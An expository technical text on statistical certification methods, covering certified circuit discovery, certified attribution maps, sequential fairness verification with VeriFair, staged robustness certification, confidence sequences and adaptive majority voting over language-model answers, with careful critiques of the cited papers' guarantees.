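SegCertify tests millions of pixels with one set of noisy copies, and the same method works for outputs that aren't made of pixels. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the parts of a neural network. The input is a set of example photographs instead of a single image, and the output marks which parts the network uses to recognise what the photographs show.

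### What a circuit is and why it changes

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for one of its abilities. Finding circuits is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out how networks compute their answers. In an image classifier, a circuit usually consists of *channels*, each of which responds to some pattern, such as fur or an eye. Anani and colleagues mainly study ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, and choose among 3,840 of its channels.

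To find the circuit for "dog", one collects photographs of dogs and scores every channel on every photograph. The score may measure how strongly the channel responds or how much it contributes to the answer (its *relevance*). The discovery algorithm then averages each channel's scores and keeps, say, the top 40% of channels in each layer.

In language models, researchers often score the connections between components instead. Given the text "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden, and Rachel gave a drink to", a good model continues with "Jessica". Researchers score a connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a sentence about other people, and measuring how much the model's preference for "Jessica" changes.

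The result depends on both sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a connection's average score as an estimate from a small sample. A cut-off then labels each connection "in" or "out", so a tiny change to the examples can make two connections with nearly equal scores swap places.

To see how much this matters, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also paraphrased the prompts and varied the search settings. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and two versions of a newer model with about a billion parameters. Nearly every kind of change produced very different circuits. Even exact scores varied widely from one input to the next, and the faster approximations that researchers use in practice added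 further noise.

### Deleting examples at random

To certify a circuit, we need a random disturbance that suits a list of examples. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed one for malware detection in *RS-Del*. Their method deletes each byte of a program independently with probability p_del, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many runs. Deletion alone protects against any *edit*, meaning the insertion, deletion or replacement of one byte. With roughly a thousand runs per program, their detector correctly classified and certified 91% of programs against any 128 edits. Checking every possible edit one by one would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

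Anani and colleagues delete examples instead of bytes, dropping each one with probability p_del. They run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples and repeat the process many times. They then follow SegCertify, with components in place of pixels and "in" and "out" as the two labels. They use a first batch of runs to guess each component's label and n fresh runs to test whether that label has a probability above τ. If the test fails, they abstain on that component.

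The certified circuit consists of the components certified "in" and the connections between them. For images, the default settings are p_del = 0.6, τ = 0.95, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. Each class has 50 photographs, so with this p_del a run uses 20 of them on average.

A thousand separate runs take about 1,000 seconds. But a channel's relevance on one photograph doesn't depend on the other photographs, so the program can compute each relevance score once and repeat only the averaging. This cuts the time to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary circuit.

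### How many edits can a circuit survive?

Let p be the probability that the algorithm includes a component after random deletions, and suppose someone replaces r of the photographs. We can apply the same random deletions to the old and new sets, so that each replacement is deleted exactly when the original is. With probability p_delʳ, all r are deleted, and the algorithm then receives the same photographs from both sets.

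In the worst case, the component loses every run in which at least one of the replacements survives. Those runs have a total probability of 1 − p_delʳ. With the new set, the algorithm therefore still includes the component with probability at least

p − (1 − p_delʳ)

The component keeps its majority if this exceeds 1/2. Since p is above τ, it's enough that p_delʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. Taking logarithms gives the largest permitted r:

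r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An added or removed photograph gets a coin of its own, and the argument is the same. A component certified "out" works the same way, with the probability of exclusion in place of p. (Huang and colleagues reach the formula by a different route, through the longest sequence that the two inputs have in common.)

With the default settings, log 0.55 / log 0.6 is 1.17, so the radius is 1. After one replacement, the inclusion probability is at least 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, which is still a majority. After two, the bound is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31. Raising τ doesn't increase the radius, because even if the algorithm always includes a component, its inclusion probability could fall to 0.36 after two replacements.

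Anani and colleagues state their theorem for datasets *fewer* than r edits away, which for r = 1 would allow no edits. The derivation and their description of the algorithm also cover datasets exactly r edits away. Huang and colleagues also give formulas for restricted edits. If photographs can only be removed, the default settings protect against four removals.

A larger radius requires more deletion, which leaves fewer examples for each run:

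| p_del | Radius at τ = 0.95 | Left of 50 examples | Left of 100 | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

With 50 photographs per class and a fixed circuit size, accuracy dropped sharply once the radius passed about 3, and the share of undecided channels rose towards 50–75%. With 1,000 photographs, the certified circuits still outperformed ordinary ones at radius 59.

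The GPT-2 Small experiments use only 100 prompts, yet the claimed radii go up to 59. At p_del = 0.99, one prompt survives on average, but in 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of runs none does. A connection can't reach τ = 0.85, the lowest threshold in these experiments, unless the algorithm also selects it in the empty runs. So every certified decision would have to match what the algorithm decides with no examples.

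The circuits perform well, which suggests that the program somehow avoids empty sets. If it redraws the deletions until at least one prompt survives, the deletions are not independent, so the formula no longer applies. The coin argument then gives a radius of 33 replacements instead of 59. At p_del = 0.95, where the radius is between 8 and 11, the problem almost disappears because only 0.6% of runs delete every prompt.

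### Does 99.9% cover each component or the whole circuit?

Anani and colleagues state a confidence of 99.9% (δ = 0.001), but their proof applies it to each component separately, using a lower confidence bound with the full δ. They add that making the guarantee hold for all components at once requires dividing δ by the number of components. Without that division, the per-component guarantee alone allows an average of up to 3.84 false decisions per ResNet-101 circuit (3,840 components × 0.001).

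The pseudocode includes a step that controls the family-wise error rate, and the accompanying text specifies a Bonferroni correction over all components. For a circuit certified this way, the 99.9% therefore applies to all the decisions together.

The joint claim takes somewhat more than twice as many runs. At τ = 0.95, the smallest sufficient n is:

| Components tested together | Share of δ for each | Unanimous runs needed |
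|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 135 |
| 3,840 (ResNet-101) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 296 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 315 |
| 32,491 (GPT-2 Small) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 338 |

The default of 1,000 runs is therefore enough for either claim, but the choice between them affects which components pass. A channel needs 971 agreeing votes out of 1,000 if its test uses all of δ, and 982 if its test uses 1/3,840 of δ. A channel that the algorithm includes with 98% probability in each run passes the easier test about 98% of the time and the harder one about 38% of the time.

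Even the joint claim covers only one circuit. Anani and colleagues certify circuits for 100 classes, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one of these circuits contains a false decision could be as high as 10%. Reaching 99.9% confidence for the whole collection would require dividing δ by 384,000, which raises the minimum number of unanimous runs from 296 to 386.

### When "undecided" becomes "absent"

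When SegCertify abstains on a pixel, it leaves that pixel blank, so readers can see where it abstained. A circuit can only include a component or omit it. Anani and colleagues omit every undecided component, so readers can't tell from the finished circuit which omitted components were certified "out" and which were undecided.

If the algorithm includes a channel in 3 of 1,000 runs, we have strong evidence that its exclusion is stable. If it includes the channel in 900 runs, the channel probably belongs in the circuit, but its 90% inclusion rate is below the threshold τ = 0.95.

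Leaving out undecided components can even remove a kind of component that every run included. For example, suppose two channels both respond to dogs' ears, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If each is selected in about half of the runs, the procedure abstains on both, and the certified circuit has no ear channel even though every run included one.

This treatment also undermines Anani and colleagues' main claim that the certified circuit stays the same for every dataset within the radius. As with SegCertify, their proof guarantees only the majority decision, which can stay the same while the vote falls below τ. Suppose the algorithm always includes a channel unless one particular photograph is present. If the original set doesn't contain that photograph, the channel gets every vote. If the photograph is swapped in, the channel gets votes only from the 60% of runs that delete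 the photograph. The channel still has a majority, but certification on the new set abstains, so the channel drops out of the circuit after a single edit.

The theorem does not cover components that were undecided on the original set, so an edit may also push such a component's vote above τ and add it to the circuit.

The proof still establishes, with 99.9% confidence, that for every dataset within the radius, the circuit a majority vote would produce contains every component certified "in" and none certified "out". The undecided components may or may not be in the circuit. A researcher could publish all three lists to give readers a stable core and an upper limit on what the circuit might contain.

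Repeating certification on the same photographs also gives slightly different circuits. In 40 repetitions with new random deletions, two certified circuits for the same class shared an average of 97.3% of the channels that appeared in either. This is consistent with the 99.9% confidence, because a channel can move between "in" and "undecided" without any certificate being false.

### Stability is proven, accuracy is measured

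Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. To test the "dog" circuit, they set every channel outside it to zero, show the network photographs of dogs, and count how many it still labels "dog". The table gives their results for ResNet-101 with relevance scores. Size is the share of channels in the circuit at peak accuracy.

| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit: accuracy | Ordinary circuit: size | Certified circuit: accuracy | Certified circuit: size |
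|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 40% | 93% | 27% |
| Naturally difficult (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 70% | 92% | 42% |

The certificate guarantees only that a decision about a component is stable, and even a very stable decision can include a useless component.

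Abstention seems to cause some of the gain. Anani and colleagues compared their certified circuits with ones that contain every channel chosen in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. These majority-vote circuits did better than the ordinary ones but much worse than the certified ones, so leaving out channels with split votes added to the gain from averaging. But whether abstention helps depends on the network. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier with a different design, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

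The accuracy measure also has a serious weakness, because a network that answered "dog" to everything would score 100% on photographs of dogs. The circuit was selected using photographs of the class it was tested on, whereas the whole network had no information about the class. The circuit's 94% against the whole network's 7% therefore does not show that the circuit is better at recognising difficult photographs.

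In the February 2026 version of their paper, Anani and colleagues report that ordinary circuits correctly labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs from other classes, while certified circuits correctly labelled only 1%. They take the low figure as a sign that the certified circuit has isolated its own class. But a network that always answered "dog" would score 0% on other classes, so the low figure could also mean that the circuit gives the same answer for almost every image. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the "dog" circuit labels a cat as a dog.

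Two further details make the first row of the table less impressive. The ImageNet test uses the same photographs from which the algorithm found the circuits, and the reported size is the one that gave the best accuracy on the test photographs. (The "up to 91% higher accuracy" in that version's abstract is a relative gain, from 19% to 37% on ImageNet-A with a different score.)

The GPT-2 Small results avoid most of these problems because the test prompts are new and the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Anani and colleagues used three tasks, including the one with Jessica and Rachel and one about continuing a sequence of years. On the two easier tasks, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy using between a tenth and a half of the connections that ordinary circuits needed. On the hardest test, which adds distracting questions and answers to the prompt, the certified circuit scored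 91% and an ordinary one 85%, and the certified circuit used about 30% of the connections.

Guaranteeing that a circuit behaves like the whole network requires a different certificate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) takes a circuit as given and uses random interventions on the network to compute confidence intervals for how faithfully the circuit represents it. In tests that include GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between circuit-discovery methods lacked statistical support. The results also depend on how one chooses the interventions, so the certificate has to specify that choice.

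*Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that checks networks mathematically, rather than sampling, to find circuits that provably agree with the model over a whole region of inputs. Anani and colleagues say this approach has so far worked only on small networks and simple images, whereas their own method doesn't require access to the internals of the discovery algorithm.

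### Certified attribution maps

An *attribution map* explains a single prediction by scoring each pixel's influence on it. An imperceptible change to the image can alter the map greatly without changing the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* turns the map into a two-label segmentation, in which the highest-scoring pixels (for example, the top 30%) are "important" and the rest are "unimportant". It recomputes the map 100 times, adding Gaussian noise to the image each time, and tests each pixel's label as SegCertify does.

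The main experiments use σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and δ = 0.001, which give a radius of 0.10. They cover twelve attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

Here it's harder to tell what the 99.9% covers. The paper uses SegCertify's sampling procedure, which corrects for testing many pixels, but doesn't describe the correction. With a Bonferroni correction, a claim about all 50,176 pixels at once would need 96 agreeing votes out of 100 for each pixel, compared with 89 for a claim about a single pixel.

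At τ = 0.95, none of the methods had any pixels certified. Even 100 unanimous votes are too few to pass at that threshold, so this result can't be used to judge the methods. A joint claim would require at least 346 copies.

At the usual threshold, RISE had the most certified pixels when the methods scored pixels directly. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. LRP, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer, had the second most, and the other methods that work backwards from the output had almost none.

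When the methods used the network's last layer instead, two simple gradient methods had the most certified pixels on the ResNet and VGG classifiers. But their maps were nearly constant grids, which were stable because they hardly depended on the input image.

The paper therefore also checks whether the certified pixels are in the right place. It joins four photographs of different classes into a square, generates an explanation for one class, and measures the share of pixels certified "important" that lie in that class's quarter. Random pixels would score 25%. When only the top 10% of pixels counted as important, RISE, LRP and a method that covers the image patch by patch scored close to 100%.

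Undecided pixels don't count in this score. On some networks, gradient methods with almost no certified pixels got the best scores, just as a classifier that answers only 50 of 1,000 inputs can have high accuracy on those 50. The paper also reports the share of pixels with a certificate, which shows the problem. Its maps mark undecided pixels in grey, so readers can distinguish pixels certified as unimportant from those whose importance is unknown.

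## Sampling until the question is settled: group fairness and adaptive sample sizes

The procedures described so far fix the number of samples in advance. This wastes work on easy cases, where they might draw a hundred thousand samples when a hundred would have been enough, and it leaves hard cases undecided when a few more samples might have settled them. However, a test designed for one look at the data doesn't keep its error rate if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops once the test passes.

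### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Take the content filter from earlier, which has to be right at least 99% of the time, with δ = 0.05. Suppose the filter falls short of 99% by a hair, and the tester moves on to the next sample size in the table below whenever the test fails. The chance of a false certificate then grows with each look:

| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance of a false certificate by now |
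|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

The second figure is the 5.0% plus the probability that the filter fails the first test and passes the second. This happens when the filter has exactly one failure in 473 trials and that failure is among the first 299, which has probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 2.6%.

Testing after every trial gives the same figures, because the number of permitted failures changes only at the sizes in the table. The growth is slow but continues toward 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a tester who can keep sampling indefinitely will almost certainly pass a filter that is close enough to the limit.

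The simplest cure is to treat each look as a separate test with its own share of δ. If we don't know how many looks we will need, the shares must form an infinite series whose sum is at most δ. A convenient choice gives look number k the share

δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

The first four looks get δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and δ/20. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the series adds up to δ. By the union bound, the probability that any look produces a false certificate is at most δ, even though the looks share most of their samples.

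Suppose we look at the filter after 400 trials, then double the number each time. The last column shows how soon a filter with a true p of 0.999 gets its certificate:

| Look | Trials so far | Share of δ = 0.05 | Failures allowed | Certificate issued by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.025 | 0 | 67% |
| 2 | 800 | 0.0083 | 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 0.0042 | 6 | 99.9% |

This takes about 650 trials on average, whereas a single test with the same chance of success always needs 1,049. Any filter that is truly better than 99% is also eventually certified, however small the margin, which no fixed sample size can guarantee.

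### Certifying that two groups get similar treatment

A fairness test shows why one may not know the right sample size in advance. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, built a tool called VeriFair that certifies *group fairness*. (LASSI, by contrast, certifies individual fairness, one person at a time.) Their main example follows the "80% rule", an American legal guideline on hiring. Women must receive job offers at no less than 80% of the rate at which men do:

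(offer rate for women) / (offer rate for men) ≥ 0.8

VeriFair needs a *population model*, a program that generates random applicants. VeriFair runs the classifier on the generated women and men and counts the offers to each group. The certificate therefore applies to the generated applicants, and if the model misrepresents the real ones, drawing more samples won't reveal the error.

In one small example, the classifier offers a job to anyone with more than five years of experience or a degree from a top-five college. The college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10. Men average 15 years of experience and women 10, both with a standard deviation of 5. We can calculate exactly that 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women get an offer, a ratio of 0.864, but for a neural network we would have to estimate the rates by sampling.

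#### From two intervals to one

VeriFair estimates each rate with a margin of error ε that fails with probability at most δ/2. By the union bound, both intervals hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The ratio is then smallest when the women's rate is at its lower end and the men's at its upper end:

(women's rate − ε)/(men's rate + ε) ≤ true ratio ≤ (women's rate + ε)/(men's rate − ε)

With 20,000 generated people in each group and δ = 0.05, VeriFair's margin is about 0.018. If the observed rates match the true ones, the ratio lies between 0.830 and 0.899. VeriFair builds its interval in steps, with one rule for inverses and another for products, and makes it symmetric around the estimate, which lowers the bottom end slightly, to 0.829.

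The same rules handle sums, products and combinations of several conditions, so a user can specify other definitions of fairness without a new proof. However, the rules can divide δ into more shares than necessary. If five minority groups are compared with one majority, VeriFair gives the majority's rate a separate share for each comparison, which makes ten shares in total when six would be enough.

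#### Stopping when the interval clears the limit

After each sample, VeriFair checks whether the whole interval lies above the limit ("fair") or below it ("unfair"). If it contains the limit, sampling continues. For this to be valid, the margin must hold at whatever moment the program happens to stop. Bastani and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Shengjia Zhao and others:

ε(δ, n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n )

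The first term widens the margin to allow for checking the result after every sample. It grows extremely slowly, because log₁.₁ n is only the number of 10% increases needed to grow the sample from 1 to n. For a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At n = 20,000, with a 0.025 share of the failure probability for each rate, the margin that permits stopping after any sample is about 1.7 times as wide, so reaching the same precision requires about three times as many samples.

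In exchange, the user doesn't have to guess how close the ratio is to the limit. In the hiring example, VeriFair can confirm a ratio of at least 0.80 after sampling roughly 6,200 people from each group. With a limit of 0.85, it would need about 123,000 from each, because the distance between the true ratio and the limit shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014 and the number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance.

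#### When the ratio lies exactly at the limit

If the true ratio equals the limit, a correct interval always contains the limit, however narrow it gets, so VeriFair runs forever unless an interval misses the true ratio. For any other ratio, it stops with probability 1, provided the men's rate isn't zero.

Bastani and colleagues saw this in their largest experiment. They trained a network to recognise drawings of dogs in a collection of human sketches, and used a second network to generate dog sketches in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. They then tested whether the classifier's recognition rate for the foreign sketches was at least 85% of its rate for the American ones. VeriFair took 301 seconds and 14,000 samples to decide this with δ = 10⁻⁵, and 606 seconds and 28,000 samples with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

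The verdict was "unfair", since the true ratio was about 0.59. When the limit was moved to 0.60, the program ran for 84 hours. At 0.59, it was stopped after 96 hours without finishing.

Stopping the program by hand is an abstention, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee. An alternative is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It can test "p is at most 0.79" against "p is at least 0.81", for example, and it stops even when p is 0.80. But the user has to accept either verdict for values of p in between, and Bastani and colleagues wanted a verdict on the exact limit.

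#### Size and speed

The sketch classifier and the generator together have about 16 million parameters. The best earlier tool, FairSquare, calculates the rates by numerical integration and never gives a wrong verdict, but the largest network in its own test collection had 37 parameters. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair finished each of the 39 problems in that collection within 200 seconds and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. FairSquare exceeded its 900-second limit on four.

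FairSquare was faster on some of the smallest problems. It took 4.1 seconds for a decision tree with 14 nodes, while VeriFair took 120 seconds. Much of VeriFair's time went into running the example programs in Python, a slow language. After Bastani and colleagues translated this program into C++, VeriFair took 0.4 seconds.

VeriFair kept between 4,790 and 524,166 people for its estimates across the 39 problems. A fixed sample size would have been far too large for most of these problems or too small for the hardest. VeriFair generates people at random and discards those who don't meet the conditions of the fairness property, so it generated about five people for each one it kept. Sampling would be much slower if a group were very rare.

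### When the classifier makes no decision about some people

VeriFair assumes that the classifier always says yes or no. A lender's classifier might instead refer difficult applications to a human, and then the ratio depends on how we count them. Suppose we run it on 10,000 women and 10,000 men:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,600 | 3,400 | 1,000 |
| Men | 6,300 | 3,400 | 300 |

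If we drop the undecided cases, the favourable rates are 62.2% and 64.9%, and their ratio is 0.96. With δ/2 for each rate and δ = 0.05, Clopper–Pearson bounds show that this ratio is at least 0.93. But the ratio only compares people who received a decision, and the classifier gave no decision to more than three times as many women as men.

For a lower bound on the final ratio to hold whatever the humans decide, we must assume the worst in both groups. We count the women's undecided cases as *unfavourable*, which lowers the numerator, and the men's as *favourable*, which raises the denominator. The women's rate can then be no lower than 56% and the men's no higher than 66%. With these rates, the ratio falls to 0.85 and the certified lower bound is 0.82.

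The opposite assumptions give an upper limit of 66/63, or 1.05. If the observed rates were exact, the final ratio could lie anywhere between 0.85 and 1.05, and sampling more people wouldn't narrow that range. If the law required 0.90, a program like VeriFair would run forever with these bounds, even though the final ratio might be far from 0.90. Someone would have to decide some of the open cases to settle the question.

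Sometimes "no decision" has a fixed meaning. If an applicant without a decision doesn't get the loan, undecided cases count as unfavourable in both groups, and the ratio is 56/63, or 0.89.

### Certifying robustness in stages

CERTIFY runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of every image to find the largest radius it can certify. Often we only need to know whether the radius reaches some value r, and for most images a small sample answers that. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, therefore split the work into stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. After guessing the top class as CERTIFY does, each stage draws fresh copies and does one of three things:

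1. It certifies the radius r if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the top class's probability is high enough.
2. It gives up if an upper bound suggests that more copies won't help.
3. Otherwise it passes the image to the next stage, and the last stage abstains.

Each of the four stages gets δ/4, which only slightly raises the number of copies that must agree. For example, if σ = r = 0.25, the top class must have a probability of at least Φ(1) = 84.1%. With δ = 0.001, the first stage certifies the image if at least 96 of the 100 copies agree, compared with 95 if it used all of δ. An image that keeps its class on 99% of noisy copies passes this stage 99.7% of the time.

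Dividing δ lowers the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. Horváth and colleagues make up for this by enlarging the last stage from 100,000 to about 120,000 copies. The required factor is 1 + ln 4/ln(1/δ), which is 1.20 for δ = 0.001.

Abstaining early uses none of δ. A separate budget β limits the probability that an early stage abstains on an image whose top class has a high enough probability. The earlier certificates have no such guarantee against unnecessary abstention. The guarantee doesn't cover the last stage, which abstains whenever the evidence is still too weak.

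On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of images, the second 16%, the third 6% and the last 3%. The number of copies fell by a factor of 20 for an ordinary noise-trained network and by 34 for one trained to answer more consistently. The share of images that received a correct certificate was the same with two, three or four stages.

At r = 0.75, the saving was only five- to sixfold. The top class then needs a probability of 99.87%, but even unanimous votes in the first two stages establish only 92.0% and 99.2%. Those stages can therefore only rule out bad images, so every certificate has to come from the last two.

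Horváth and colleagues needed the savings because they smooth an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of ten gives steadier answers under noise, but each noisy copy has to be run through all ten networks. Sampling in stages let them certify the ensemble at r = 0.25 with 55 times fewer copies. They also skipped the other five networks whenever the first five agreed, and together the two changes cut the time by a factor of 67.

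### Intervals that hold after every sample

Using four stages is a compromise between having few stages, where an image that narrowly misses at 1,000 copies needs 10,000 more, and having many, where each stage gets only a small share of δ. Voráček avoids fixed stages by using *confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence gives a new interval for p after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ, *all* of these intervals contain p. One can therefore stop sampling at any time and for any reason.

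His first construction computes a Clopper–Pearson interval after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on samples, and uses each interval until it computes the next. The kth interval gets the share δ/(k(k + 1)), as in the series at the start of this section.

It might seem better to compute a new interval after every sample, but then the shares have to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of samples. The width of the interval becomes proportional to

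√((ln(1/δ) + ln t)/t)

If the sample size doubles between looks, it reaches t at look number log₂ t, so ln t becomes ln ln t. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can improve on that by more than a constant factor. In his experiments, Voráček increases the sample by 10% between looks instead of 100%, so that sampling for an easy image can stop before the next power of two.

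#### Betting against a value of p

The second construction tests each candidate value of p by betting against it. A winning bet on success pays 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet on failure pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If p is the true probability of success, the game is fair, and no strategy makes money on average.

The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each round, a fraction q on success and the rest on failure. The fraction is the success rate so far, pulled slightly towards one half:

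q = (successes + ½)/(trials + 1)

The pull keeps the gambler from staking everything on success after a run of successes and losing it all at the first failure. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/p, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler in a fair game who starts with 1 unit has a probability of at most δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ. We discard a value of p if the wealth in its game reaches 1/δ (1,000 units for δ = 0.001), so we discard the true value with probability at most δ, however long we play. The bets don't depend on p, so the gambler needs to play only once, and the surviving values always form an interval.

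If every trial succeeds, the successive values of q are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and their product after n trials is about 1/√(πn). The method discards p once

pⁿ ≤ δ/√(πn)

where the single Clopper–Pearson test needs only pⁿ ≤ δ. To show that p is at least 0.99 with δ = 0.05 takes 680 clean trials instead of 299. The plain doubling scheme takes 1,024, because the evidence is still too weak at 512 and the scheme doesn't look in between.

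Voráček measured the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is robust at a given radius:

| Radius | Four stages (Horváth and colleagues) | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting reduced the number of copies by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, but the gain varies between networks. When Voráček retrained the same network and repeated the experiment, the factor was only 1.2 to 1.9. In a different task, where sampling continued until the interval for p was narrower than 0.01, the four-stage method took about 769,000 copies and each confidence sequence took about 200,000.

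#### A randomized Clopper–Pearson bound

Voráček also improves the bound for a fixed number of samples. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound often leaves part of δ unused, and adding a random number W between 0 and 1 puts that part to use. The lower bound L then solves

P(Bin(n, L) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, L) = k) = δ

W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one.

With two trials and δ = 0.05, the ordinary lower bound is √0.05 ≈ 0.224 if both trials succeed. If the true p is 0.5, this bound is never too high, so the allowed 5% chance of error goes unused. The randomized bound after two successes is √(0.05/W), where W is uniform on [0, 1], and it exceeds 0.5 when W is below 0.2. Two successes have probability 0.25, so the bound is too high with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Voráček proves that the chance of error equals δ for every p, and that no valid interval rules out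 wrong values of p more often.

Robustness certificates gain the most when the network almost never changes its answer. With 100 unanimous copies and δ = 0.001, a typical W of 0.5 raises the largest possible radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. With 100,000 copies, the same W raises it from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

These gains have an odd drawback. If the vote is unanimous and W is below δ, the method certifies that p is 1 and the radius is infinite, which any reader of the certificate would know is absurd. This happens in one unanimous vote out of 1,000. The failure probability still stays within δ because the method uses probability that the ordinary bound would have left unused. An operator must also draw W only once, since redrawing it until the radius looks good is another form of repeated testing.

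### Sampling a language model's answers

A common way to improve a language model's accuracy is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This is a majority vote like that of a smoothed classifier, except that the randomness comes from the model itself. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for deciding after each answer whether to continue. The rule abstains if the majority answer is unlikely to be identified within a fixed sample limit.

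The difficulty of a question depends on the *gap* between the probabilities of the two most common answers. BARS estimates the gap with an interval that holds at every sample size, and proceeds as follows:

1. It samples answers until the lower end of the interval exceeds a set threshold, such as 0.1, or until it reaches a cap.
2. If the gap passes the threshold, BARS calculates how long a run of identical answers it must see to keep the error below the target rate r*. It waits for such a run, then returns the most frequent answer overall.
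3. If it reaches the cap first, BARS checks whether the remaining samples would suffice for a gap as small as the lower end. If so, it uses them all and returns the majority answer. If not, it refuses.

All of this concerns the model's most frequent answer. If the model is consistently wrong, BARS will return the wrong answer with high confidence.

#### What the guarantee on refusals is worth

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds for a cautious version of the rule. The probability that BARS answers and names the wrong majority is at most r* + δ. For refusals, they prove

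P(BARS refuses a question that the remaining samples would have settled) ≤ δ + B

where B is the probability that BARS refuses such a question *although its interval for the gap is correct*.

The second bound guarantees very little, because it would hold even for a rule that refused every question. A wrong refusal can happen when the interval is wrong, which has probability at most δ, or when the interval is correct, and B is defined as the probability of this second case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that B has no general limit and has to be measured.

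Their simulations show how large B can be. They allowed 1,000 samples with a cap of 250 and set both r* and δ to 0.05. For a gap of 0.4, such as 60% against 20%, the 750 samples left at the cap would have identified the majority almost without error. The cautious version still refused 96.7% of the time, so B was at least 0.92. It always refused when the gap was 0.2, although 750 samples would have been enough there too. When the gap was 0.8, it always answered but used an average of 997 of the 1,000 samples.

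The main cause is the width of the interval. For a gap of 0.4, the lower end reaches the threshold only after about 2,000 samples, and for a gap of 0.2, only after about 22,000. BARS gives sample number t a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/t², the kind of schedule Voráček found wasteful in the long run, and then divides that share among the possible answers. Liu and colleagues suggest intervals based on betting as a first improvement.

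Refusal does make sense for some questions. In simulations with a gap of 0.05 or less, a plain majority vote over 200 samples was wrong 21% to 33% of the time. Liu and colleagues also prove that any rule needs at least on the order of 1/gap² samples to separate two close answers reliably.

#### Results on mathematics questions

For real questions, Liu and colleagues replaced the conservative interval with a much narrower one that has no proof behind it. They sampled up to 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to each of 80 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 80 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

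| | GSM8K: answered | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: samples | MATH: answered | MATH: accuracy | MATH: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 81% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50% | 82.5% | 7.8 |
| Majority of 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8 | 100% | 70.0% | 8 |
| Majority of 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% | 16 |
| Stop after 3 identical answers in a row | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |

Accuracy here means the share of answers that were correct. BARS scores higher because it leaves questions out. On the MATH questions, it answered 40 and got 33 right. It refused the other 40, although the majority answer from 16 samples was correct on 26 of them. Liu and colleagues' abstract describes the refused questions as ones the model is unable to solve, but that was true of at most 14 of these 40. On GSM8K, the majority answer was correct on 10 of the 15 refused questions.

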